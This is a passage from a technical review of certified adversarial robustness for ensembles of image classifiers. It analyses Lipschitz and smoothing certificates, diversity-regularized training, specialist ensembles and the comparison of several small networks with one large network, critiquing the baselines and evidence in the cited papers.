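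If the gap and L are all we know about a network, this radius can't be improved. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves this by constructing a function with the same gap and the same L whose top two scores meet at exactly that distance. A particular network may still be safe against much larger changes. Petrov and colleagues give an example with a single input value x and two classes, whose scores are x − 1 and 1 − x. At x = −1 the scores are −2 and 2, so the gap is 4, L is 1 and the certificate covers changes of up to 2 either way. But lowering x widens the gap, so any decrease is safe. The certificate misses this because the Lipschitz constant measures how steep the scores are, but not which way they slope.

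Petrov and colleagues therefore keep the gradients themselves, which list how fast a score rises with each pixel value. They collect the gradients that a score has anywhere in the input space into a set S, and call the score S-Lipschitz. To test a perturbation against one rival class, they take all the gradients of the rival's score minus the top score, and find the largest increase, D, that any of them gives for this perturbation. The perturbation can reduce the margin by at most D, so the rival can't overtake the top class if D is no larger than the margin. If this holds for every rival, the answer is certified.

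The certified region no longer has to be a ball, and Petrov and colleagues prove that it always contains the region certified by the Lipschitz method, whatever the norm. Working with the difference of two scores also helps, which is why RobBoost bounds margins directly. In another example with one input value, analyzing the two scores separately certifies changes between −0.25 and 0.17, while analyzing their difference certifies every change up to 1.

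For an average, the members' gradients add up in proportion to their weights αⱼ. If all members have the same top class, their margins mⱼ over a given rival add up in the same way, so the average certifies a perturbation against that rival whenever

Σ αⱼDⱼ ≤ Σ αⱼmⱼ

Most of the results below follow from this inequality.

### Three outcomes at one input

Petrov and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

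- **Gain:** the average certifies every perturbation that any member certifies, and some that no member does.
- **In between:** the average certifies everything that all members certify, and nothing that no member certifies.
- **Loss:** the average certifies only part of what all members certify.

If the certificates are balls around the input, the average's radius is larger than every member's, smaller than every member's, or between the smallest and the largest. Regions of other shapes can overlap in such a way that none of these cases applies.

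Suppose first that the members agree on both the top class and the runner-up, and that each member is equally smooth in all classes. Then Dⱼ is the same for every rival, so the runner-up alone decides each certificate. If every member fails on some perturbation, each Dⱼ exceeds its mⱼ, so the weighted sum of the Dⱼ also exceeds that of the mⱼ. The average's robustness therefore lies between that of its least and most robust members, whatever the weights. Petrov and colleagues consider this situation common because members that share a training method often agree on the top two classes.

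With ordinary Lipschitz constants, the average's radius therefore can't exceed that of its best member. In one example, a member with a gap of 1 and a constant of 0.5 has a radius of 1, and a member with a gap of 0.75 and a constant of 0.2 has a radius of 1.875. Their equally weighted average has a gap of 0.875, a constant of 0.35 and a radius of 1.25. This is below the mean of the two radii because the member with the smaller radius contributes more to the average's constant.

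When the certificates have different shapes, however, an outcome in between can still be an improvement. In the two-pixel example for RobBoost, each member is safe up to an l-infinity radius of 0.07 and the average up to about 0.117. Every perturbation that the average certifies is also certified by at least one member, but neither member certifies them all. Petrov and colleagues make the same point with two members that are robust in different directions and whose average has a more balanced certificate.

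If the members share a top class, their average certifies every perturbation that all of them certify, even if they differ in smoothness and in their runners-up. This is because the certification inequality holds for each member and each rival class, so it also holds for the sum. Different runners-up can make the average more robust than its members, because the members are then weakest against different rivals. If the members have different top classes, some choice of weights always makes the average's top two scores equal, which leaves it with no certificate.

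The table shows these cases for two equally weighted members with the same Lipschitz constant, where the prediction gap determines the radius.

| Scores of member 1 | Scores of member 2 | Scores of the average | Members' gaps | Average's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.25 |
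| (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.8, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 |
| (0.52, 0.48, 0) | (0, 0.48, 0.52) | (0.26, 0.48, 0.26) | 0.04 and 0.04 | 0.22 |

In the second row, both members give the first class 0.5 but split the rest differently, so neither rival class is close to the first in the average. In the third, two confident members cancel each other out. The last row shows that members with different top classes can also produce an average more robust than either of them, but the class it favors is neither member's top class. The theory compares the sizes of certificates and doesn't consider whether the certified answer is correct.

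### How far the gap can rise

Petrov and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the average's gap, assuming that each member's scores are positive and sum to one, as probabilities do. Let r be the largest gap among the members and K the number of classes.

1. A member's top two scores sum to at most 1 and differ by at most r, so its top score is at most (1 + r)/2. The average's top score can't be higher than that.
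2. At least (1 − r)/2 is then left for the other K − 1 classes. The average's runner-up gets at least an equal share of it, (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)).
3. The average's gap is therefore at most (1 + r)/2 − (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)).

The larger the best member's gap, the less averaging can increase it. With ten classes and a best gap of 0.2, the limit is 0.6 − 0.044, or about 0.56, so the gap could almost triple. With a best gap of 0.9, the limit is about 0.94, an increase of 5%.

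The limit can be reached, but with ten classes this takes nine members that share a top class and each put all their remaining probability on a different runner-up. Two members can raise a gap from 0.2 to at most 0.4.

Petrov and colleagues give a sufficient condition for averaging to improve robustness when two equally smooth members have the same top class. The condition holds if each member's margin over the other's runner-up is larger than the other's own margin over that class, and both members give low scores to all remaining classes. They think members are unlikely to meet this condition unless training encourages it.

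When the members differ in smoothness, the limit on how much the radius can rise depends on the smaller of the two gaps, the Lipschitz constants of the score differences, and how much those constants vary between pairs of classes. If the constants all equal some M, the radius can rise by at most (1 − smaller gap)/M, a bound that adds little to the fact that a gap can't exceed 1. A member that is much more sensitive for some pairs of classes than for others leaves room for a larger increase. Petrov and colleagues expect sensitivity to vary less between pairs in robust members, but they don't measure this variation.

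One simulation of the gaps used 1,000 ensembles of two to four members, with random scores for four classes assigned to each member. With equal weights, the average had a smaller gap than every member in 43.2% of the ensembles and a larger gap than the best member in only a handful. However, random members usually disagree about the top class, so these figures are weak evidence about trained networks.

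### Gaps in trained ensembles

Petrov and colleagues used the four ensembles of trained networks that Horváth and colleagues had released. Three have six ResNet20 networks each for CIFAR-10, and the fourth has three ResNet50 networks for ImageNet. Petrov and colleagues smoothed each member separately with Gaussian noise and averaged the results with equal weights. They evaluated 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500 ImageNet images. Smoothing gives every member the same Lipschitz constant under the l2 norm, √(2/π)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so comparing gaps is enough to compare robustness.

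| Ensemble | Mean gap, one member | Mean gap, best member at each image | Mean gap, average | Average above best member | Average below worst member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 1.4% | 10.2% |

The average almost never beat whichever member was best on a given image, and it beat one fixed member on only 35% to 48% of images. The mean gap was slightly lower for the average in all four ensembles, though at σ = 1 on CIFAR-10 the difference is lost in rounding. Petrov and colleagues conclude that someone who cares about robustness would do better to pick one member than to average them.

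The mean includes these gaps whether or not the answer is right, so it can shrink without the verified error rising. When all members have the same top class, the average's gap is at least the mean of theirs. A fall in the mean gap must therefore come from images on which the members disagree, where at least one member is wrong.

Petrov and colleagues describe two images on which the average was less robust than any of its members. The six σ = 1 networks split between "horse" and "deer" on a CIFAR-10 photograph. Their smallest gap was 0.09, and the average's was 0.0069. On an ImageNet photograph of an overskirt, the three networks gave three different answers, all wrong. Their smallest gap was 0.21, and the average's was 0.0076. Averaging cut the certified radius for the overskirt almost thirtyfold, but only for wrong answers, so it couldn't raise the verified error. Petrov and colleagues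 suggest that the small gaps may be a good sign, since people would also hesitate over these images.

When margins are measured for the correct class, the average's smallest margin at any image is at least the weighted mean of its members' smallest margins. A member's smallest margin is negative when that member is wrong. In the table's third row, if the first class is correct, the members have margins of +0.6 and −0.6, and the average has 0. The average therefore loses both one member's correct certificate and the other's wrong one.

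### From single inputs to a test set

Comparing the average with the best member at each image also sets a standard that no single member meets. Suppose two members agree on the correct class and the runner-up for two images. Member 1 has gaps of 0.6 and 0.1 between these classes, and member 2 has gaps of 0.1 and 0.6. The average has a gap of 0.35 on both images, between the two members' gaps. If a certificate requires a gap of 0.3, each member certifies one image and the average certifies both. If it requires 0.5, each member certifies one and the average certifies none. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that an average could be worse than the best member at every input and still be more robust overall than any one member.

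A user also cannot take the answer and certificate of whichever member has the largest gap, because this would be unsound for the same reason as the original cascade.

The certificates in this theory can also be loose. Brau and colleagues describe smoothing as a Lipschitz constraint on a different scale. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each smoothed score gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, which leads to the radius formula from Cohen and colleagues. For smoothed scores of 0.95 and 0.05 at σ = 0.5, the certificate based on the gap of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.28, while Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 0.82.

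How much an ensemble can gain depends on the choice of formula. Nine ideal members with these scores would keep the top score at 0.95 and lower the runner-up's to 0.0056. That raises the gap by 5% but the sharper radius by 27%, from 0.82 to 1.05. Confident members can therefore gain more than the limit on the gap suggests, although real members won't come close to this ideal.

For deterministic networks, a certificate that assumes the average is as steep as its members may underestimate the average's robustness. If two linear members have margins with gradients of length 1 at right angles to each other, the gradient of their average has length 0.71, so its true l2 radius is 1.41 times what a Lipschitz constant of 1 certifies. Keeping the gradients, rather than only their lengths, would recover the full radius for linear members. For a real network, however, S has to include gradients from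 the whole input space, which point in many directions. Petrov and colleagues mention a local version that uses only the gradients near the image and is valid only there. They also note that verifiers that don't rely on Lipschitz properties may certify more than the paper's theory predicts.

With two classes, their limit equals the best member's gap, so an average of smoothed members can't improve on that gap. The limit doesn't apply when averaging comes before smoothing. In the earlier example of three independent members that are each right on 70% of the noisy copies, combining their answers on each copy raises the gap from 0.4 to 0.57. This is why Horváth and colleagues could find larger certified radii for ensembles of the same kind of networks. They too found the largest effect near decision boundaries, where a single network's answers are least consistent.

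### Agreement and accuracy

Petrov and colleagues suggest requiring members to agree on the top class, because this rules out a loss of robustness. But when all members give an image the same label, the average gives that label too, so members that agreed on every image would have the same clean error as their ensemble. Petrov and colleagues see this as another example of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

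The tension at a single image doesn't determine what happens over a whole test set. An average can correct some errors on images where its members disagree and have steadier margins on images where they agree. Whether both errors fall depends on how many images there are of each kind, which has to be measured.

### Measured ensembles of Lipschitz networks

The ensembles that Li and colleagues trained in 2021 are a fairly direct test. Each neuron in their networks outputs the largest absolute difference between an input and its corresponding weight, plus a constant. If no input changes by more than ε, neither does the output, so every network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the l-infinity norm. A certificate at ε = 0.3 therefore requires a gap of more than 0.6 between the highest class score and the second highest.

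Ten small networks had higher certified accuracy than one on all four datasets. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it rose from 7.85% to 10.77% at 8/255; the gains on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 were described earlier. Clean error fell from 11.92% to 7.96% on MNIST, from 23.14% to 17.16% on Fashion-MNIST and from 86.11% to 80.62% on CIFAR-100, but stayed at about 59% on CIFAR-10. The Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100 results don't have the inconsistency between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack that casts doubt on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results. On both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100, clean error fell so far that the members must have disagreed on many images, yet certified accuracy still rose.

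The average of the five large networks certified slightly fewer images than a single one, which fits the prediction that robust members gain little from averaging. Clean error was unchanged on MNIST and fell by a third of a point on Fashion-MNIST. The limit on the gap can't explain these results by itself, because it assumes that each network's scores sum to one, and the scores of these networks don't have to. For example, averaging two members with scores of (2, 1.9, −1) and (2, −1, 1.9) raises the gap from 0.1 to 1.55, while the formula would allow at most 0.325.

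Li and colleagues also trained single networks of various sizes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which allows a comparison at nearly equal parameters.

| Network | Weights, millions | Clean error | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small network (LeNet design) | 0.7 | 59.17% | 31.64% | 29.54% |
| Ten small networks, averaged | 7.0 | 59.11% | 31.38% | 33.42% |
| One network, AlexNet design | 7.7 | 59.60% | 31.51% | 29.50% |
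| One network, VGG design | 26.8 | 59.98% | 30.86% | 28.56% |
| One convolutional network | 51.8 | 51.10% | 36.13% | 33.72% |
| One fully connected network | 123.2 | 48.96% | 38.22% | 35.17% |

The ensemble's certified accuracy is almost 4 points higher than the AlexNet design's, but the two are equally accurate under attack, so the doubt about the ensemble's certified figure matters for this comparison. The single network is also a weak baseline, since it does no better than a network with a tenth of its weights. Li and colleagues attribute this to the neurons, which pass on so little gradient that deeper networks are hard to train.

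Later Lipschitz networks use ordinary layers with constrained weights and train better, but even the best of them tend to underfit their training data, according to *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023). Adding large dense layers at the end of the network improved the paper's results. Averaging can reduce errors that vary between members, but not errors that all members make because they are too small. However, *LipNeXt* reports that the gains from enlarging a single Lipschitz network used to level off quickly, and that its own design improves both clean and certified accuracy on four datasets. No certified average of these newer networks appears to exist.

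Smoother members may also be more alike. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2024) found that lowering the Lipschitz constant of each member makes that member more robust, but makes an adversarial example for one member more likely to fool the others. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), which includes the same work, attributes this to a loss of diversity among the members. *LOTOS* proposes training corresponding layers of different members to be orthogonal, so that they respond to different input directions. This training raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 by 6 percentage points against attackers who can't see inside the networks.

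That improvement was measured with attacks, and a certificate based on the gap and a fixed Lipschitz constant wouldn't register it.

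## Training the members to differ

Networks trained on the same images by the same method learn to rely on similar features, so a perturbation that fools one often fools the others. *LOTOS* tries to prevent this, but its evidence comes from testing against attacks, not from certification. Other researchers have trained members to differ and then certified the ensemble.

Members can differ in at least three useful ways. The gradients of their margins can point in different directions, so that no single perturbation lowers every margin quickly. They can have different runner-up classes, which widens the gap between the top class and the runner-up in the averaged output. Or each member can protect only some of the classes, while the others protect the rest.

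### A condition on gradients and margins

Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) derived a condition for an average to be robust to l2 perturbations in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*. For an image that the average classifies correctly and one rival class, let m be the weighted average of the members' margins and G the weighted average of those margins' gradients. If the margins were linear, the average would be safe against that rival within l2 radius r whenever r‖G‖ ≤ m, as in RobBoost's formula.

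Real networks curve. Yang and colleagues assume that every class score is β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Within a distance r, curvature can then shift the margin by at most βr² from the linear estimate. This gives two conditions:

- If r‖G‖ ≤ m − βr² for every rival, the average is robust at radius r.
- If the average is robust at radius r, then r‖G‖ ≤ m + βr² for every rival.

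An ensemble can meet the first condition through large margins or through gradients that partly cancel. If two members have equal margins and gradients of equal length, the gain depends only on the angle between the gradients. The table does not account for curvature.

| Cosine of the angle between the gradients | Length of G, relative to one member | Radius of the average, relative to one member |
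|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 0 (right angle) | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Two accurate members can't have opposite gradients everywhere, because the margin for "cat" has to fall in both as the input changes from a photograph of a cat to one of a dog.

A small amount of curvature can cancel the smaller gains. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this result for curved networks, in which the radius is multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the curvature term relative to the margin. If the term can be as large as a tenth of the margin, the factor is 0.82. The guaranteed radius is then 1.16 times a member's when the gradients are at right angles, but only 0.84 times when their cosine is 0.9. Combining similar members is therefore guaranteed to increase the radius only if they are almost linear.

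The paper describes diverse gradients and large margins as necessary and sufficient for a robust ensemble, which is more than the theorem proves. The theorem's necessary condition and its sufficient condition differ by 2βr², so they coincide only for linear networks. Neither condition requires diversity, since several copies of one network with a small gradient also satisfy both.

For an ordinary network, β is so large that the theorem is useless. Averaging the network's scores over Gaussian noise reduces β to at most 2/σ², but that is still too large for the radii at which the method later does best. Since m can't exceed 1, the first condition fails whenever r is above σ/√2, or about 0.71σ. Above that radius the second condition always holds, because the gradient of a smoothed margin is never longer than about 0.8/σ. The theorem therefore can't be used to distinguish robust ensembles from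 fragile ones at these radii. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes coarse there and rely on experiments.

The certificates in those experiments come from the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues, with the members' outputs combined on each noisy copy of the input, so they don't depend on the theorem.

### The training method

Diversity Regularized Training (DRT) adds two penalties to the members' usual training loss. They apply to each pair of members that both classify a noisy training image correctly:

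- The gradient penalty is ‖gᵢ + gⱼ‖, where gᵢ is the gradient of member i's margin over its own runner-up class.
- The margin penalty is −(mᵢ + mⱼ), the negative sum of the two members' margins over their runners-up.

Training can lower the gradient penalty by turning the two gradients away from each other or by shortening them. Yang and colleagues intend training to do both. They argue that shortening the gradients alone would hurt accuracy, and that changing only the angle is hard because the cosine has a limited range.

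The penalty also doesn't quite match the theorem for averages. If member 1's runner-up is "dog" and member 2's is "deer", the penalty adds the gradients of two different margins. Making these gradients cancel doesn't necessarily protect the average against either class.

Each ensemble has three members of the same design: LeNet (a small convolutional network) on MNIST, ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues first trained the members without the penalties, then fine-tuned them jointly using DRT for the same number of passes through the data. They combined members either by averaging or by taking the answer of the member with the largest gap on each noisy copy. The second rule is sound here because it labels each copy before the labels are counted. The two rules gave nearly identical results, so the figures below are for averaging.

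The DRT paper calls the extra training time negligible. On CIFAR-10, with members trained with Gaussian noise, a DRT training step took 3.82 seconds. A SmoothAdv step took 6.39 seconds because it has to attack the training images every time. The comparison omits the initial training of the three members, and fine-tuning doubles the number of passes.

### Results with and without the penalties

At radius 1.5 on CIFAR-10, one SmoothAdv network certified 21.9% of the images, a plain average of three such networks certified 24.2%, and an ensemble of three networks trained with DRT certified 30.3%. Yang and colleagues conclude that plain ensembles improve certified robustness only marginally, usually by less than 2 percentage points. This fits their ImageNet results and most of their MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 the plain average gained more than 2 points in 10 of 18 comparisons, and as much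 as 6.2 points.

The paper's main results also make DRT look better than any single DRT ensemble is. For each radius, the paper uses the test images to choose the best result from three noise levels and many penalty weights, and reports only that result. With Gaussian members on CIFAR-10, it reports 81.5% at radius 0 and 24.9% at radius 1.5, but these figures come from different ensembles. The ensemble that certifies 24.9% at radius 1.5 gets only 51.2% at radius 0.

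The appendix lists the individual settings. The next table compares them on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with one row for each ensemble.

| Certified accuracy at radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian network | 68.2% | 44.9% | 23.1% | 10.0% |
| Three, plain average | 69.4% | 47.5% | 29.2% | 13.3% |
| Three, DRT with small weights | 69.7% | 50.8% | 30.8% | 15.9% |
| Three, DRT with large weights | 51.2% | 42.4% | 33.6% | 24.9% |
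| One SmoothAdv network | 60.6% | 47.9% | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| Three, plain average | 61.1% | 48.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% |
| Three, DRT with small weights | 61.9% | 50.2% | 37.9% | 25.0% |
| Three, DRT with large weights | 56.4% | 48.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% |

With small penalty weights, DRT beats the plain average at every radius, by 0.3 to 3.3 points with Gaussian members and 0.6 to 2.2 points with SmoothAdv members. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so many of these gains are individually within sampling error, but their consistency makes a small real improvement likely. Large weights give the gains emphasized in the paper, but they lower accuracy at radius 0 by about 18 points with Gaussian members and 5 points with SmoothAdv members.

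The same trade-off appears on the other datasets. For Gaussian members on ImageNet, DRT raised certified accuracy at radius 2 from 21.6% to 24.2% and lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 58.2% to 52.2%. On MNIST, certified accuracy at radius 2.5 rose from 12.9% to about 29%, while accuracy at radius 0 fell from 96.3% to 91.3%.

Better training of one network achieves about as much. In Yang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 comparison, one MACER network has a larger average certified radius than three Gaussian members trained with DRT at all three noise levels (0.556 against 0.551, 0.726 against 0.687, and 0.792 against 0.744). Three SmoothAdv members trained with DRT beat the MACER network at the two higher levels. At σ = 1 they reach 0.868, compared with 0.730 for the paper's single SmoothAdv network. But Horváth and colleagues got 0.844 from a single SmoothAdv network of the same design at the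 same noise level. The test images differ, but much of the apparent gain at σ = 1 probably comes from a weak baseline.

### Most of the gain is in each member

Yang and colleagues also certified individual members of the DRT ensembles. These are the CIFAR-10 results for Gaussian members, again with the best settings at each radius.

| Radius | One ordinary network | Three ordinary networks | One DRT member | Three DRT members |
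|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 53.6% | 56.2% | 57.9% |
| 1 | 23.1% | 29.2% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| 1.5 | 13.6% | 15.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 8.9% | 15.4% | 16.4% |

At radius 1.5, the DRT ensemble certifies 11.3 points more than one ordinary network, and a single DRT member certifies 10.6 points more. One DRT member also beats three ordinary networks at every radius in the table. Yang and colleagues write that they were surprised to find the members so robust on their own.

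A more likely explanation for this result than diversity is that DRT's gradient penalty mostly shortens each member's own gradients, which makes that member more robust and leaves less variance for averaging to remove. If DRT had turned the members' gradients in different directions, averaging should help DRT members more than ordinary ones, but it helps them less. At radius 1, averaging adds 0.6 points for DRT members and 6.1 for ordinary networks. With SmoothAdv members at radius 1.5, it adds 1.7 points after DRT and 2.3 without it.

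A simple control would test this by fine-tuning one network for just as long, with a penalty on the length of its own gradient. The paper doesn't include this control, so DRT is better evidence for a way of training single networks than for training members to differ.

### Members that protect different classes

Dividing the classes among the members is a more direct way to make them differ. Jonas and Evans did this on MNIST with a training method that lets the user choose which changes of label to guard against. One member might learn to keep the labels of even digits from being changed, and another the labels of odd digits. Each member still classifies all ten digits, and all have the same five-layer design.

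On their own, these specialists certify few images outside their own classes. The network that protects even digits certifies 77.5% of the images it is responsible for but only 38.0% of all images. The one that protects only the digit 3 certifies 84.2% of the 3s and 8.5% of all images. Averaging their scores gives a much better result, here for l-infinity perturbations of size 0.1:

| Networks | Certified accuracy | Clean error |
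|---|---|---|
| One network protecting all digits | 72.7% | 5.0% |
| Two, each protecting five similar digits | 78.1% | 3.0% |
| Five, each protecting two digits | 85.3% | 1.7% |
| Ten, each protecting one digit | 85.6% | 1.5% |

Both errors fall as members are added, and the first five members give nearly all of the gain. A vote over certified answers would have failed, because only one of the ten specialists protects any given image. With five members, Jonas and Evans could certify almost no images by majority. Averaging works because it uses the sizes of the margins, so one strongly protected margin can outweigh the losses of the others.

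It matters whether a member is trained to protect images of certain digits or to protect images from being changed into certain digits. When one member protected images from being changed into even digits and the other from being changed into odd digits, their ensembles certified only 35.6% of the images. An image of a 3 has to be safe against all nine other digits, but each member protects it against only about half of them.

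Jonas and Evans also tried a stricter rule that returns a label only if all members agree and otherwise rejects the image. To cause an undetected error, an attacker must make every member give the same wrong label, so a certificate from any one member is enough. If the average is certified, so is this rule, because the members can't all prefer the same wrong class while their average prefers the correct one. With ten members, the rule certified 85.4% of the images and misclassified 0.1% of the unmodified ones, but it rejected another 9.7%. Its certificate is also weaker than the others in the report, since an attacker can still force a rejection.

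The single network in this comparison is very weak. The small networks that Wong and colleagues released in 2018 certify about 95% of MNIST images at the same perturbation size, with a clean error of about 1%. One such network has a lower clean error than the ensemble of ten, and its certified accuracy is more than 9 points higher. Both groups use the same kind of linear bounds, and Jonas and Evans describe their single network's training as equivalent to the standard certified method.

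They don't explain the difference. The verifier can't be the only cause, because clean error doesn't depend on it and the single network's clean error, 5.0%, is about five times too high. Something must have gone wrong in the networks' design or training. This affects the ensemble's gain, because having fewer digits to protect helps a network most when it protects all ten poorly. A well-trained network with 95% certified accuracy on MNIST leaves little room for specialists to improve.

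The experiment also lacks an ensemble of ten networks that each protect every digit, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from specialization and how much from averaging ten networks. CIFAR-10 would be a better test of specialists because single certified networks struggle on it, but Jonas and Evans tested only on MNIST.

### Diversity training without certificates

Most work on diverse ensembles has measured robustness only with attacks. Pang and colleagues introduced an influential method, ADP, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019). It removes the top class from each member's probabilities and rewards members for spreading the remaining probability over different classes from one another. With five ResNet20 members on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a standard gradient attack at an l-infinity radius of 0.01 rose from 37.4% to 44.2%, with no loss of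 clean accuracy.

The gain disappeared under better attacks because the original ones had stopped too early. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues tested a released ADP ensemble with a reported accuracy of 48.4% at that radius. Larger attack steps reduced its accuracy to 26%, 250 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 10%, and three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary toward the original image, reduced it to 0%.

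Tramèr and colleagues broke two other ensembles at a radius of 0.031, about 8/255. One trains each member on a different two-way split of the classes and combines their answers like an error-correcting code. Its accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. The other takes a majority vote among networks that store their numbers at different precisions, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%. Tramèr and colleagues repeat the 2017 conclusion of He and colleagues that combining weak defenses still gives a weak defense. *ATHENA* (2020) argues the opposite, that many diverse weak defenses together can be strong. With more members, the error of its worst ensemble fell from 50% to 26%, but this was against only one attack, and that kind of evidence had misled earlier work.

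Training members to have loss gradients that point in different directions has not been enough on its own to resist strong attacks. Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed this method, called GAL, in 2019. *DVERGE* (2020) reports that an eight-member GAL ensemble had 38.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.01, but only 0.9% at 0.03. In *TRS* (2021), members trained only for different gradient directions kept 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack at radius 0.02, but 0% under stronger attacks at radius 0.01. When the training also made each member smoother, accuracy under the stronger attacks was about 50%.

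These methods were mainly designed to stop attacks on one member from transferring to the others. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) examined three-member ensembles trained with ADP, DVERGE and TRS and found that no member was robust to an attack aimed directly at it. An attacker who knows the whole ensemble can attack all the members at once.

New methods of this kind continue to appear, and *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes their two main aims as making outputs more varied and reducing the transfer of attacks. Recent results for ensembles without special training are no more encouraging. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors against attacks transferred from other models. The plain ensembles averaged a balanced accuracy (the mean of the per-class accuracies) of 0.87,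 lower than some individual models.

Yang and colleagues tested the certified robustness of ADP and GAL by training three Gaussian ResNet110 networks with each method and smoothing their average. At radius 1.5 on CIFAR-10, ADP certified 16.8% of the images and GAL 15.4%, while the plain average certified 15.9%. The results were similarly close at the other radii. So neither ADP's varied runners-up nor GAL's varied gradient directions clearly improved on plain averaging.

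Only theory supports training members to have different runners-up. One certified experiment favors dividing the classes among members, but its baseline was too weak for the result to be conclusive. The best certified evidence for making members' gradients differ is still RobBoost's sequential training on MNIST, which also lacked a control for the extra training. The best-supported way to improve an ensemble by training is to make each member more robust, which improves a single network too.

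## Several small networks against one large network

If better training helps one network as much as several, the case for an ensemble depends on whether several small networks are more certifiably robust than one large network with the same total number of weights. Only a few comparisons of certified networks come close to matching the number of weights. Their results vary with the size of the perturbation, the training method and the quality of the single network.

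### The arithmetic of a fixed budget

A layer that connects 1,024 neurons to another 1,024 has about 1.05 million weights, and so do four layers together that each connect 512 neurons to 512. Side by side, the four small networks form a network of width 2,048, twice that of the large one, with three quarters of its possible connections missing. In general, k equal networks with the same total number of weights as one large network are each narrower by a factor of √k, and together they have √k times as many neurons.

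The layers next to the input and output don't follow this rule, because only one of their two sides gets narrower. Connecting the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 1,024 neurons takes 3.1 million weights, while connecting them to four sets of 512 neurons takes 6.3 million. If the large network is fully connected and has two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, four networks with the same total number of weights can each have only about 310 neurons per layer. Together they have about 1,240 neurons at each level, a fifth more than the large network instead of twice as many. Convolutional networks stay closer to the rule because their first layer is small.

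The large network can combine any feature with any other and has to learn each feature only once, while each small network has to learn its own edge and texture features with half the width. The large network is also trained as a whole, so it can learn to offset one sensitivity with another, which separately trained small networks do only by chance.

The four small networks start from different random weights, so averaging can remove some of the variation between training runs. Their interval bounds also start out tighter. If a neuron has n incoming weights, drawn at random with variance 1/n, their absolute values add up to about 0.8√n, and each layer widens the intervals by roughly that factor. The factor is about 26 for a width of 1,024 and 18 for a width of 512, so after five layers the large network's intervals are nearly six times as wide as a small network's. Certified training then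 shrinks these sums in both kinds of network, so the advantage may not last.

### RobBoost against a larger network

Zhang and colleagues wanted to make an ensemble of small networks more robust than a single large one, and they seem to have succeeded on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Classifier | Size | Verified error | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobBoost | 5.6 MB | 74.27% | 60.94% |
| Equal-weight average of all members | 10.0 MB | 74.50% | 62.89% |
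| One ResNet | 40 MB | 78.22% | 71.33% |

The equal-weight average already beats the ResNet, so RobBoost's choice of weights contributes only 0.2 of the 4 points in verified error.

Sampling error can't explain either gap. The ResNet's clean error is more than 10 points higher than RobBoost's, which has a standard error of 3 points if the ensembles' clean errors come from only 256 test images, as seems likely. The verified errors probably come from all 10,000 test images, since they aren't multiples of 1/256, and would then have a standard error of about 0.4 points.

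However, the ResNet is a weak baseline. Its figures come from the 2018 experiments of Wong and colleagues, whose networks benefited little from extra weights at this radius. The next table adds two of their other designs, Small and Large, with the results Mangal and colleagues list for the best single network of each. The weights are counted from the published designs.

| Network | Weights | Verified error, 2/255 | Clean error, 2/255 | Verified error, 8/255 | Clean error, 8/255 |
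|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 million | 53.57% | 39.14% | 79.42% | 72.40% |
| Large | 2.5 million | 47.35% | 32.30% | 83.96% | 80.99% |
| ResNet | 4.2 million | 46.11% | 31.72% | 78.22% | 71.33% |
| RobBoost | about 1.5 million | 49.51% | 34.77% | 74.27% | 60.94% |

At 8/255, Large has more than eleven times the weights of Small and does worse on both errors. The ResNet has about twenty times the weights of Small, and its verified error is only 1.2 points lower. Beating it says little about what a well-trained network of that size could do. (By this count its weights would fill about 16 MB, not 40 MB, so the ensemble's advantage in size may also be smaller than it looks.)

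At 2/255 the result reverses, and both larger single networks have lower verified and clean error than RobBoost. Zhang and colleagues omit this comparison. They compare their ensembles with published single networks only at 8/255 and on MNIST at 0.3.

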